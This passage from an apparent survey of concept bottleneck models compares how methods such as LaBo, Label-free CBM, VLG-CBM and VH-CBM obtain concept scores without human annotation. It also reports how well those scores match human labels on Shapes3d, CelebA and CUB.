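Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to turn the residual into concepts. They add a set of randomly initialized vectors and train them to supply whatever the named concepts lack. At first, these vectors have no meaning that a person could state. The method moves them into the concept list one at a time until no unnamed vectors are left. It trains each one to help with classification, penalizing distance from the phrases in a large bank of candidates.

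The candidate words are nouns and adjectives from scene graphs, which are structured descriptions of the objects in a photograph and their properties. Shang and colleagues chose simple words because they doubt that CLIP can reliably recognise concepts such as "amphibians" or "perennial". The penalty pulls a vector towards several similar phrases at once, so the vector's meaning may still fall between them.

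### CLIP's similarities as concept scores

LaBo doesn't train an extractor either. It computes the CLIP similarity between the image and each phrase, and passes these scores directly to the final layer. Debole and colleagues point out that this makes its scoring equivalent to that of Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts. The two methods differ in how they choose and weight the phrases.

LaBo passes the rows of its weight matrix through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. Because no concept can have a negative weight, an explanation can't include "this is a lemon because it is not orange". LaBo also uses the language model to set the starting weights, which helps when there are only a few labelled images to learn from.

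When both were trained on all the training images, LaBo averaged 85.7 percent accuracy over 11 datasets and a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features averaged 87.4 percent, so using phrases lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points.

*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) needs no training, even for the final layer. It keeps a very large bank of concepts and retrieves the ones closest to each image. A sparse regression then approximates the image's vector as a weighted sum of a few of the retrieved concept vectors, so each image gets its own short list of concepts. The method compares that sum with the class names, just as CLIP would compare the image. However, the weights are chosen to rebuild CLIP's representation of the image, so they don't show which concepts separate one class from another.

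These methods all require CLIP or a similar model. A hospital or factory may already have a classifier that works well on its own images, but LaBo can only replace that classifier, not explain it. CLIP also has to process every new image, which Debole and colleagues consider a real drawback in use.

### Training another network to match CLIP

Label-free CBM removes both restrictions by using CLIP only during training. It first computes a table P with a row for every training image x_i and a column for every concept t_j:

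P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j)

For ImageNet, with more than a million images and about 4,500 concepts, the table has over five billion entries. Filling it takes relatively little computation because CLIP encodes each image and each phrase only once, and multiplying these encodings gives the table's entries.

The method then takes any backbone f and adds a layer W_c, which turns the features into one score per concept:

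f_c(x) = W_c f(x)

The weights in W_c start as random numbers, and the backbone stays frozen. Training adjusts each row of W_c until its scores follow the same pattern across the training images as the matching column of P. If CLIP gives certain photographs its highest scores for "a red head", the new layer should too.

To measure the match, Oikarinen and colleagues designed a function they call "cos cubed". Write q for the new layer's scores for one concept over all the training images, and p for CLIP's. The function rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, raises every number to the third power, and takes the cosine:

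sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Cubing the scores makes the strongest matches count for far more than the rest. Suppose one image has a rescaled score of 3 in both lists and another has 1 in both. In an ordinary cosine, they add 9 and 1 to the numerator. After cubing, they add 729 and 1. Most concepts are absent from most photographs, but CLIP's scores for those photographs still vary for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Without cubing, much of the layer's training would go into copying that variation.

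Oikarinen and colleagues tested cos cubed on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit stands for a known class. An automatic tool described each unit by finding the phrase whose CLIP scores best matched the unit's activity. Across four sets of images, the tool named the right class for an average of 10.4 percent of the units with the ordinary cosine and 63.3 percent with cos cubed. An older function reached 76.8 percent, but it can't serve as a training objective because it isn't differentiable.

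Some concepts never match well, perhaps because the backbone's features lack the necessary information. After training, a fifth filter on the concept list recomputes the similarity on validation images and drops every concept that scores below 0.45. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this cut-off by hand, as the level at which a unit seemed interpretable. In a test on ImageNet, the filter removed 82 of 4,462 concepts and barely changed accuracy.

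The filter's stated purpose is to make sure that the concepts are truthful, but it only compares the new layer with CLIP. It can detect where the layer has failed to learn from CLIP, but not where CLIP itself is wrong. If CLIP gives strainers a high score for "a hat", a layer that copies the mistake will pass.

### The sparse final layer

Label-free CBM rescales each concept score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images, then trains a final layer with the same kind of elastic-net penalty as Post-hoc CBM. It sets α to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty pushes weights to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues adjusted λ until each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, this left 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million.

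After the rescaling, a score below zero means that the concept is less evident than in the average training image, and the explanation marks it with the word "NOT". For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed the most to the total, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised it.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared their model with the ordinary network. A sparse layer can lower accuracy even without concepts, so they also trained one directly on the backbone's features, with the same number of weights per class as in their model.

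| Dataset | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, sparse final layer | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On ImageNet, the CBM loses a little over four points of accuracy, and sparsity appears to account for nearly two of them (middle column). On both CIFAR datasets and Places365, the CBM is more accurate than the sparse network without concepts. One likely reason is that the concept list was written from the class names, so thirty concept scores can distinguish the classes better than thirty general-purpose features.

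The CIFAR models are also more accurate than Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts, which uses the same backbone on these datasets. The size of the lead is less certain because the reported accuracies for Post-hoc CBM differ. Oikarinen and colleagues list 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56.0 percent on CIFAR-100, while the Post-hoc CBM paper gives 83.3 and 60.0 percent.

Building one of these models took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Running the backbone and CLIP over the training images took most of that time. The results can be saved and reused to try a different final layer.

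### Labels from an object detector

CLIP's score for a whole image doesn't show where a concept is, or whether CLIP is responding to the concept at all. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replace it with Grounding DINO, the model that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase. They turn its boxes into labels as follows:

1. A language model lists the visible features of each class, as in Label-free CBM.
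2. For each training image, Grounding DINO receives the phrases listed for that image's class. It returns boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence.
3. The method discards boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less.
4. An image gets the label 1 for every phrase that still has a box, and 0 for every other phrase on the full list.
5. Phrases without a box in any training image leave the list.

The last step is meant to remove concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music", an example Srivastava and colleagues take from Label-free CBM. The test is lenient, because a single box with a confidence of 0.16 anywhere in the training data is enough to keep a phrase.

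The second step makes the labels depend partly on the image's class, not only on what is in the picture. Grounding DINO never looks for phrases that belong only to other classes, so the image gets a 0 for all of them. If "yellow skin" is on the list for lemons but not on the list for bananas, every photograph of a banana is labeled "absent" for yellow skin, however yellow the banana is.

With the labels in place, training resembles that of the original CBM. A layer on top of the backbone learns to predict each label o from the image. If p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the loss for that label is

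−[o log p + (1 − o) log(1 − p)]

Each concept is missing from most images, so the method also adjusts the loss to keep the zeros from swamping the ones.

During training, the method also sometimes crops an image to one of its boxes and changes the labels so that only that box's concept counts as present. This trains the layer to recognise a black wing, for example, without the rest of the bird or the branch behind it. The new labels are sometimes wrong, because a crop labelled only "black wing" may also show black feathers or a white wing bar.

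The final layer is sparse, as in Label-free CBM, but Srivastava and colleagues make it much sparser. They compare methods at an average of five non-zero weights per class, partly to limit leakage. With CLIP's image encoder as the backbone, the results were:

| Dataset | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.69% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.82% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
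| ImageNet | 24.27% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB | 41.97% | 31.35% | 60.38% |

VLG-CBM is clearly ahead, but neither of the other two methods was designed for so few concepts. LaBo can't limit how many concepts it uses, so Srivastava and colleagues added their own sparse final layer to it. VLG-CBM's lead over Label-free CBM on ImageNet shrank to less than half a point when they averaged six settings between 5 and 30 weights per class.

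VLG-CBM can also use other backbones. It reached 75.79 percent accuracy on CUB with a network trained on birds, and 73.15 percent on ImageNet with a network trained on ImageNet. Label-free CBM reached 74.31 and 71.95 percent on the same datasets, but used at least five times as many weights per class. The detector's labels thus add one or two points of accuracy and allow much shorter explanations.

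VLG-CBM's explanations are also more direct than Label-free CBM's because they rely less on the absence of concepts. A birdwatcher can check "blue head" more easily than a list of colours that the bird doesn't have. Srivastava and colleagues found that, among the five largest contributions to each prediction on CUB, 23.1 percent came from the absence of a concept in Label-free CBM, compared with 0.56 percent in VLG-CBM.

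### Asking questions and writing descriptions

For their baseline CBM, Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small version of LLaVA, whether each concept was present in each training image, then trained an extractor on the yes-or-no answers. The trained CBM does not need LLaVA.

An answer is easier to interpret than a similarity of 0.25, but it takes more computation. CLIP processes each image once for the whole concept list, while this approach requires a separate question for every pair of image and concept. Debole and colleagues used about 4,800 training images of birds and 112 concepts, which comes to more than half a million questions. Applying the same approach to ImageNet with Label-free CBM's concept list would require over five billion. Debole and colleagues suggest that larger models might give better labels, but note that CBMs seldom use them because of the computation involved.

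The answer also has to be yes or no. If a branch hides the wing, or the belly is between red and brown, the label won't show that the case was doubtful.

*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduced LangCBM, which keeps the vision-language model in the classifier and uses its text as the bottleneck. The model describes the visual concepts in an image, then a small second stage extracts the concepts from the description and predicts the class from them. A person can intervene by correcting the description.

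This resembles the captions in Caption Bottleneck Models, but there the captioning model uses a fixed prompt and gets no further training. LangCBM first trains its model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and can then train it further by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). The paper reports that LangCBM's concept and class accuracy is competitive with other CBMs, and that its accuracy after interventions is high.

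If people write the example answers that LangCBM learns from, at least some of the annotation work returns, and if another model writes them, LangCBM also learns to imitate that model's mistakes. The vision-language model also has to write a description for every new image, which is far slower than multiplying a feature vector by a matrix.

### Doing without CLIP

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) argues that a CBM trained on CLIP's scores explains a classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity and may also inherit CLIP's biases. Its method needs only a trained classifier, the names of its classes and a text encoder trained without images.

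It begins by putting each class name into a short sentence, such as "an image of a goldfish", and encoding it as a vector u_k. A small network then learns to map the classifier's features f(x) to a vector z in the same space. For each image, it compares z with all the class vectors, and training brings the resulting class probabilities as close as possible to those of the original classifier. If o_k is the original probability of class k, the loss is

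L = −Σ_k o_k log( exp(z · u_k) / Σ_j exp(z · u_j) )

This step needs images but no labels, since the classifier's own output is the target. In tests on 40 classifiers, the new version was about 0.2 points less accurate than the original on average.

Any word can now serve as a concept, because the text encoder can place it in the same space. Sammani and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words, after removing class names, their synonyms and broader categories. The score of a concept is the similarity between z and the word's vector. Its weight for a class is the similarity between the word and the class name, so the final layer needs no training. With the concept vectors as the rows of a matrix C and the class vectors as the rows of U, the totals for all classes are

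z CᵀC Uᵀ

If CᵀC were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be exactly the converted classifier without any concepts.

With this method, the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used older network, fell from 76.1 to 73.9 percent. Label-free CBM reached 71.95 percent with the same kind of network. The method's best result, 86.4 percent, came from a much stronger backbone that originally scored 87.5 percent. Sammani and colleagues also report that their models outperform CBMs built on CLIP, but most of that lead comes from better backbones. With a ViT-B/16 backbone, their method reached 79.3 percent, while Discover-then-Name reached 79.5 percent with CLIP's version of that architecture.

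The word "unsupervised" in the title applies only to the conversion. The original classifiers learned from ImageNet's labels, and CLIP did not.

A more serious doubt is whether the concept scores reflect what is visible in the image. The small network learns to place an image near the names of its likely classes, without any evidence about colours or parts. The text encoder puts "goldfish" near "orange" because of how people use the words. A photograph of a black goldfish could therefore get a high score for "orange" just because the classifier recognised a goldfish.

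The same doubt applies to one of the paper's own examples, a photograph of a dumbbell for which the top concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier has learned to associate dumbbells with arms, as other researchers have found. But the concept could also come from the text encoder, which would connect dumbbells with lifting even if every training photograph showed a dumbbell on the floor.

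### The routes side by side

In the table, "scorer" means the model that supplies the concept scores or labels. A free choice of backbone means the method can work with an image network unrelated to the scorer.

| Route | Method | Scorer | Does the scorer run at prediction time? | Free choice of backbone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from labelled examples | Post-hoc CBM | None; people label example images | No | Yes |
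| Directions from text | Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts | CLIP | Yes | No, CLIP only |
| Similarities used directly | LaBo | CLIP | Yes | No, CLIP only |
| Concepts retrieved for each image | Zero-shot CBM | CLIP or a similar model | Yes | No |
| Layer trained to match similarities | Label-free CBM | CLIP | No | Yes |
| Labels from boxes | VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | No | Yes |
| Labels from answers | Debole and colleagues' baseline | LLaVA | No | Yes |
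| Written descriptions | LangCBM | A vision-language model trained for the task | Yes | No, the scorer processes the image itself |
| Features mapped into a text space | Sammani and colleagues' method | A text encoder and a small mapping network | Only the mapping network; the word vectors are computed once | Yes, if the network is already a trained classifier |

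## Do the concept scores agree with human annotators?

Most papers that introduce a CBM without annotated concepts measure how often it predicts the right class, but seldom check whether the concepts it scores highly are in the image. Debole and colleagues checked this in 2025 by comparing the outputs of CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA with human labels for the same images.

Every scorer used the same concept list, taken from the annotated datasets with small changes of wording. For example, "has_wing_color::white" became "white wing". Every phrase therefore had a human label to compare with, and phrases such as "loud, rasping voice", which is on Label-free CBM's own list for birds, couldn't affect the results.

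The tests used three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of a single object in a coloured room, and the task is to detect a red pill. Its 42 concepts are ten colours each for the floor, wall and object, plus eight sizes and four shapes. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels that range from "eyeglasses" to "attractive" and "big nose", and the task is to predict the person's gender from 39 of these labels. For CUB, the task is to name the bird's species from the usual 112 attributes.

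Disagreement with a dataset's labels means different things in different datasets. A program drew the Shapes3d pictures, so a scorer that labels a red floor blue is wrong. Two people could easily disagree about whether a nose is big. On CUB, the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same labels, so a scorer can be marked wrong even when it describes the photograph correctly.

### How well the labels match

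Precision is the share of a scorer's "present" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the concepts actually present that the scorer labels as present. The table gives both, averaged over all concepts in a dataset.

| Scorer | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
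| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

None of the three scorers agrees well with human annotators on all three datasets. Grounding DINO comes close to the human labels on birds but does badly on simple coloured shapes. LLaVA is the best of the three scorers on faces, though its labels there are still often wrong.

CLIP's figures are somewhat inflated. CLIP produces similarities rather than yes-or-no labels, so Debole and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for each concept, and they fitted it to human labels from a small part of the test set. On Shapes3d, they instead took the colour, size or shape with the highest similarity in each group. A user without human labels couldn't fit the cut-offs, and the other two scorers were not adjusted using such labels.

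It is safer to compare the scorers within a dataset than to compare one scorer across datasets, because the averages were probably not all calculated the same way. Debole and colleagues report "macro" averages, which for a yes-or-no concept usually means calculating one figure for "present" and one for "absent", then averaging the two. On that definition, a scorer that always answers "absent" has a recall of 0.5 (1 for "absent" and 0 for "present"), and CLIP's recall of 0.58 on the birds is not much better. All but one of the Shapes3d figures are well below 0.5, so they probably come from a different calculation, perhaps because only one colour in each group can be right.

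### Help from the class name

LLaVA reached a precision of 0.92 on the birds, but its prompts included the answer to the classification task. Debole and colleagues show in their appendix that each prompt stated the image's class before asking whether the image contained the concept. Given the species name, LLaVA could label a crow's wing as black without using the photograph, and the label would count as correct because CUB's concept labels are the same for every image of a species.

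The class name is much less useful on Shapes3d, where it only indicates whether the picture contains a red pill. It gives LLaVA no information about the floor or the wall, which may be one reason LLaVA did so much worse there.

The procedure also biased LLaVA's results slightly towards "absent". If LLaVA answered neither yes nor no, the procedure prompted it once more and, if it still gave neither, recorded the concept as absent.

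Grounding DINO may have had similar help on the birds. In VLG-CBM's original procedure, the detector looks only for phrases listed for the image's own class. If the 2025 tests kept this procedure and used CUB's attributes for each species as that species' list, the detector could hardly have made a false "present" label, because CUB gives every photograph of a species the same labels. That would explain how a detector that did poorly with coloured walls reached a precision of 0.97 on phrases as specific as "buff nape". The precision would then reflect the lists more than the detector's accuracy.

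### Why the simplest pictures were the hardest

Surprisingly, the worst results came from Shapes3d, the pictures of coloured blocks. Debole and colleagues suggest that two things affect label quality: whether the scorer's training data included phrases close to the concept, as it probably did for hair colours and glasses, and whether the images resemble those it was trained on. They think the second matters more on Shapes3d, because any large vision-language model has been trained on plenty of colours and shapes, but few computer-generated rooms like these.

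The concept list probably also contributed. It separates "lime" from "green" and "azure" from "blue" and "navy blue", and its sizes include "big", "slightly big" and "very big". A person who saw only one picture couldn't reliably tell a big object from a slightly big one either. These labels make sense only in comparison with the rest of the dataset, which none of the scorers received.

The quality of such a scorer on one dataset doesn't predict its quality on another. Someone who had checked Grounding DINO's labels only on CUB could not have predicted its problems on Shapes3d. Checking a scorer on a new task takes at least some human labels from that task, which is the expense these methods were meant to avoid.

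### Good classes, poor concepts

A CBM learns from the labels, so their quality matters. Debole and colleagues therefore also trained LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM with the fixed concept lists, along with an ordinary CBM that learned from all the human labels. They compared how well each model predicted classes and concepts.

For the concepts, they report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. A perfect scorer has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

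Some of the published values are much too low for this definition. LaBo has 0.31 on Shapes3d and 0.25 on CUB, which would make it far worse than random guessing. Debole and colleagues kept these values in the 2026 journal version and still describe them as areas under the ROC curve. *Concepts Worth Having*, which Debole and colleagues published a month later, gives LaBo an AUC of 0.72 on Shapes3d and 0.66 on CUB. LaBo's class scores on these two datasets are the same in both papers, so the difference probably comes from how the concepts were measured rather than from a change in the models.

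The older values would make sense as areas under the precision-recall curve. On that measure, a random scorer gets roughly the share of images that have the concept, which averages 14 percent on Shapes3d, 22 percent on CelebA and 20 percent on CUB. Neither paper confirms this, and the older values shouldn't be read as ordinary AUCs. The next table uses the newer values. The class score is the F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

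| Model | Shapes3d: class F1, concept AUC | CelebA: class F1, concept AUC | CUB: class F1, concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all human labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.27, 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.91 |

On CelebA, all three models trained without human concept labels predict the class better than the CBM trained with them, although their concept scores are much worse. On CUB, Label-free CBM names the species nearly as well as the model trained on full annotations, but its concept scores are slightly worse than chance. A birdwatcher checking its explanations against the photographs would often find them wrong, even when the species was right.

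On CUB, VLG-CBM's concept scores are close to the human labels, but it names the species less accurately than Label-free CBM. On Shapes3d, it does poorly at both matching the human labels and classifying the images.

Debole and colleagues trained 25 models per dataset and found that models with better concepts tended to predict classes better on Shapes3d but worse on CelebA. Picking the CelebA model with the highest class accuracy may therefore mean picking one with poor concepts. Part of the reason is leakage, which the same tests detected in every model on CelebA.

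Two details of the set-up make the older methods look worse than they might in normal use. To keep the concept lists the same, Debole and colleagues turned off Label-free CBM's filters for poorly matched concepts, so its average includes concepts it would normally have removed. LaBo's class score on CUB is low because it used CLIP's image encoder, while the other models started from a network trained on birds.

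### What training adds to the errors

Poor concepts can come from training as well as from poor labels. Except for LaBo, these models learn to predict the scorer's scores, and their predictions can be worse than the scores themselves.

The journal version shows some of this, because Debole and colleagues measured the scorers' labels and the finished models the same way. On the older scale, Grounding DINO's labels for CUB score 0.98, but VLG-CBM's concepts score only 0.79. LLaVA's labels score 0.74, and the CBM trained on them scores 0.43. The true losses may be smaller, since this kind of measure can treat yes-or-no labels differently from graded scores.

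The newer figures for CLIP show the same pattern. On CUB, LaBo uses CLIP's similarities directly and gets an AUC of 0.66, while Label-free CBM trains a copy of them and gets 0.45, a problem that checking CLIP's scores alone would not have revealed. The filter that normally catches such failures was off, so a finished Label-free CBM may not do as badly, but the result shows why the filter is needed.

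### Would a stronger scorer do better?

These results are for the particular models tested. CLIP dates from 2021, and the version of LLaVA was small, chosen to balance quality against speed. Debole and colleagues didn't test a larger model, such as Llama 3.2 Vision.

Some newer methods use a more capable annotator. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to name the concepts and label a selected set of images, and reports better concept predictions than earlier CBMs. Its concepts come from the internal features of a trained network rather than from a list that experts have already labelled, so comparing it with the figures above would require people to label the same images for the same concepts.

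*Concepts Worth Having* doesn't settle the question either, because its May 2026 comparisons use the same three methods as the year before, with CLIP and Grounding DINO as the scorers. A stronger model may well have narrowed the gap, especially on images as plain as those in Shapes3d. A fair test of such a model would have to leave the class name out of the prompt. Otherwise, a better result on CUB might only mean that the model has better information about bird species.

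Debole and colleagues recommend against relying on stronger models alone. They suggest accounting for the scorer's confidence during training and asking people to label the concepts it handles badly.

### Spreading a few expert labels

*Concepts Worth Having*, by Debole and colleagues, presents VH-CBM ("Vision-plus-Human-guided CBM"). CLIP's scores for "black wing" may be inaccurate even when its image vectors for photographs of black-winged birds are close together. If an expert labels a few of those photographs, the method can extend the labels to others with nearby vectors.

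The method needs a concept list, a large set of images with class labels, and a small subset on which an expert has labelled the concepts. It then works as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns every training image into a vector z.
2. For each concept, the method fits a Gaussian process to the vectors of the expert-labelled images.
3. The Gaussian processes estimate the concept scores for all the other training images.
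4. A linear final layer learns to predict the class from these scores.

A new image goes through the same steps. CLIP encodes it, the Gaussian processes score its concepts, and the final layer predicts the class. CLIP's text encoder isn't involved, so the wording of a concept has no effect on its score.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown value from known values nearby, and also estimates how uncertain the result is. It needs a rule for how strongly two images should influence each other. VH-CBM uses

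K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

Here ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the images' vectors, ρ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance, and α sets the overall scale. The method learns ρ and α from the data.

For example, suppose α and ρ are both 1. A new photograph lies at a distance of 0.5 from one that an expert labelled "yellow" and at a distance of 2 from one labelled "not yellow". The formula gives 0.88 for the near photograph and 0.14 for the far one, so the new photograph gets a score close to that of the near one. If both labelled photographs were far away, neither would have much influence, and the score would stay near a default value with high uncertainty.

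Some concepts exclude each other. A floor in Shapes3d can be red or blue but not both, so the method treats its colour as one concept with ten possible values. It fits a separate Gaussian process for each value, which gives a list of scores s(z). A learned matrix A then mixes these scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(colour = j | z) = E[ softmax(Aᵀ s(z))_j ]

The E stands for an average over the scores that are plausible under the Gaussian processes. Because the probabilities must add up to one, strong evidence for red lowers the probability of the other nine colours. The model therefore also learns from the expert's single label "red" that the floor isn't any of those nine, so it needs fewer labels.

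### How much work is 340 images?

The experiments begin with 40 randomly chosen images that have a human label for every concept. Each of the next five rounds adds as many labels as it would take to annotate another 60 images in full. The final total is equivalent to 340 fully annotated images, which is 0.71 percent of the training images for Shapes3d, 1.4 percent for CelebA and 7 percent for CUB.

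VH-CBM spreads these labels over more images by using active learning, so the expert doesn't have to label what the model can already predict with confidence. Each round starts with 95 images drawn at random. For CelebA, which has 39 concepts per image, this gives 3,705 image-concept pairs, and the expert labels only the 2,340 with the highest uncertainty.

The budget is small compared with a full annotation, but 340 images with 112 concepts per bird still come to about 38,000 labels. The active version may also require the expert to look at up to 515 different images, because each image needs only some of its labels.

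Debole and colleagues measured concept accuracy with the macro F1, again averaged over the concepts:

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all human labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| CBM with 340 images' worth of labels | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

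The largest gain is on Shapes3d, where CLIP's own scores were poor but its image vectors evidently separate colours and shapes. On CelebA, VH-CBM is well ahead of the models without human labels but eight points behind the fully annotated CBM, which reaches only 0.77, perhaps because some attributes are matters of opinion.

On the CUB bird images, VH-CBM with CLIP is only three points ahead of VLG-CBM, which reportedly used no human concept labels. CUB also suits a method that spreads labels between similar images. All the birds of a species share the same labels, so the labels for one annotated crow are also correct for every other crow that CLIP places nearby. A random sample of 340 training images would include roughly 160 of the 200 species. If an expert labelled each bird as it appears in its photograph, the labels would vary more within a species, and the method would probably need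 more of them.

VH-CBM also keeps its class accuracy, with a class F1 of 0.99 on Shapes3d, 0.98 on CelebA and 0.80 on CUB. The CUB score is well above the fully annotated CBM's 0.69, but the two models use different backbones, so the difference doesn't show that a few labels work better than full annotation.

### What the Gaussian process contributes

The same labels can also train a linear probe, a much simpler method that uses a linear layer to predict concepts directly from the backbone's image vectors. It is similar to the version of Post-hoc CBM that finds concept directions from labelled examples. If the probe did as well as VH-CBM, the improvement would come from the labels, not the Gaussian process.

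How well the concept scores agree with human annotators depends on the backbone and the dataset. Debole and colleagues compared VH-CBM with a linear probe on four datasets, the three above and a set of skin lesions, using two backbones for each. VH-CBM's concepts were more accurate in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were CelebA and the skin lesions, both with the DINOv3 backbone, where the linear probe did as well or slightly better. They suspect that a straight boundary is enough to separate the concepts in those two cases, so a more flexible model would not help.

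The comparison also favored VH-CBM, because its labeled images were selected while the linear probe learned from random ones. When VH-CBM used random images as well, it still led in six cases when labels were scarcest, but in only four by the end. The advantage of the Gaussian process seems to shrink as labels accumulate.

Actively choosing which images to label made little difference to the final result. With CLIP, the active version scored one or two points higher in concept F1 than the random version on Shapes3d, CelebA and CUB. With DINOv3, the random version scored two points higher on Shapes3d and CelebA, and the two versions tied on CUB. Someone trying the method could start with random images and lose very little concept F1.

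VH-CBM got its best results on the birds with DINOv3, a model trained only on images (and different from the detector Grounding DINO). Its concept F1 was 0.89 and its class F1 was 0.88. The method therefore works without a vision-language model, as long as the backbone places images with the same concepts close together. For fine details of plumage, a model trained without language may do this better than CLIP.

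### Scores that can be read as probabilities

The clearest advantage of the Gaussian process is calibration. Concept scores are well calibrated if they match how often the concept is present. Among images with a score of 0.8 for "black wing", about 80 percent should show a black wing. Calibrated scores let a user tell which scores are reliable and decide which concepts to check by hand.

To measure this, Debole and colleagues sort the images by their score for a concept. Let S_j be the score of image j, and let R_j be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. They add up the differences over the first k images:

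C_k = (1/n) Σ_{j ≤ k} (R_j − S_j)

The calibration error is the distance between the highest and lowest values of C_k. Suppose ten images all score 0.9, but only two show the concept. The differences add up to 2 − 9 = −7, and dividing by ten gives −0.7, so the error is about 0.7. For well-calibrated scores, the differences largely cancel and the error is close to zero.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
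|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all human labels | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| LaBo | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The linear probe matches VH-CBM on Shapes3d but has a far larger error on faces and birds. LaBo's large errors are expected, because CLIP's similarities are not probabilities.

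The fully annotated CBM labels nearly every concept in Shapes3d correctly, yet its calibration error is 0.38. If its scores were close to 0 for absent concepts and close to 1 for present ones, the error would be near zero. The scores must therefore be on the right side of the cut-off but far from the true frequencies. Rescaling them by fitting two numbers per concept to a few human labels might fix much of this, much as the 2025 tests used human labels to find cut-offs for CLIP. The comparison doesn't include the older models with rescaled scores, so it may overstate how much of the improvement requires a Gaussian process.

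### Where a few labels are not enough

VH-CBM can extend a distinction from labelled images to new ones only if the backbone's vectors contain it. If two snakes differ in a fine pattern but the backbone gives them the same vector, labelling one will give the other the same score. More labels won't help much until the backbone separates the two patterns. The uncertainty estimate may also be low when the score is wrong, because the new image lies close to a labelled one.

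VH-CBM also needs access to the image vectors, so it can't build on a strong vision-language model that is available only through a chat window. The backbone also has to run on every new image, as in LaBo. Debole and colleagues suggest avoiding this by training a separate extractor on the Gaussian processes' scores, but Label-free CBM's results on CUB show how much such a copy can lose.

Fitting the Gaussian processes takes about 9 minutes per round on Shapes3d and 45 on CelebA or CUB, using one powerful graphics processor. The expert's time is likely to cost more than the computing. Adding a concept later also requires new labels from the expert, whereas CLIP can score a new phrase immediately, though the score may be inaccurate.

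## Can the model be accurate when its concepts mean nothing?

On CUB, Label-free CBM named the species nearly as well as a fully annotated model, although Debole and colleagues found its concept scores no better than chance. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. They gave a CBM lists of terms that had nothing to do with the images. One list had 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs" and "qkfns". Another came from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and included "magistrate", "ecclesiastical" and "mancipatio".

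With either list, a CBM with linear layers classified more than 85 percent of the photographs correctly. A sensible list from GPT-3 raised this to about 88 percent, a gain of less than three points. A linear classifier trained directly on the same backbone's features, without concepts, reached 91.3 percent. Without the sensible list, the CBM can still print an explanation for each photograph, but it consists of terms like "jurisprudentes" and "fifth".

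### Why two linear layers are not a bottleneck

In Label-free CBM, Post-hoc CBM and VLG-CBM, the concept layer multiplies the backbone's features z by a matrix W_c, and the final layer multiplies the resulting scores by a matrix W_F. Leaving out constants, the class totals are

W_F (W_c z) = (W_F W_c) z = W z

The final layer's weights W_F and the concept matrix W_c multiply into a single matrix W = W_F W_c, which is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. Each row of W_c is one concept's direction in the space of features. If there are as many independent directions as features, some W_F can produce any given W. Training the final layer for accuracy can therefore lead to the same classifier as training without concepts, whatever the concepts are named.

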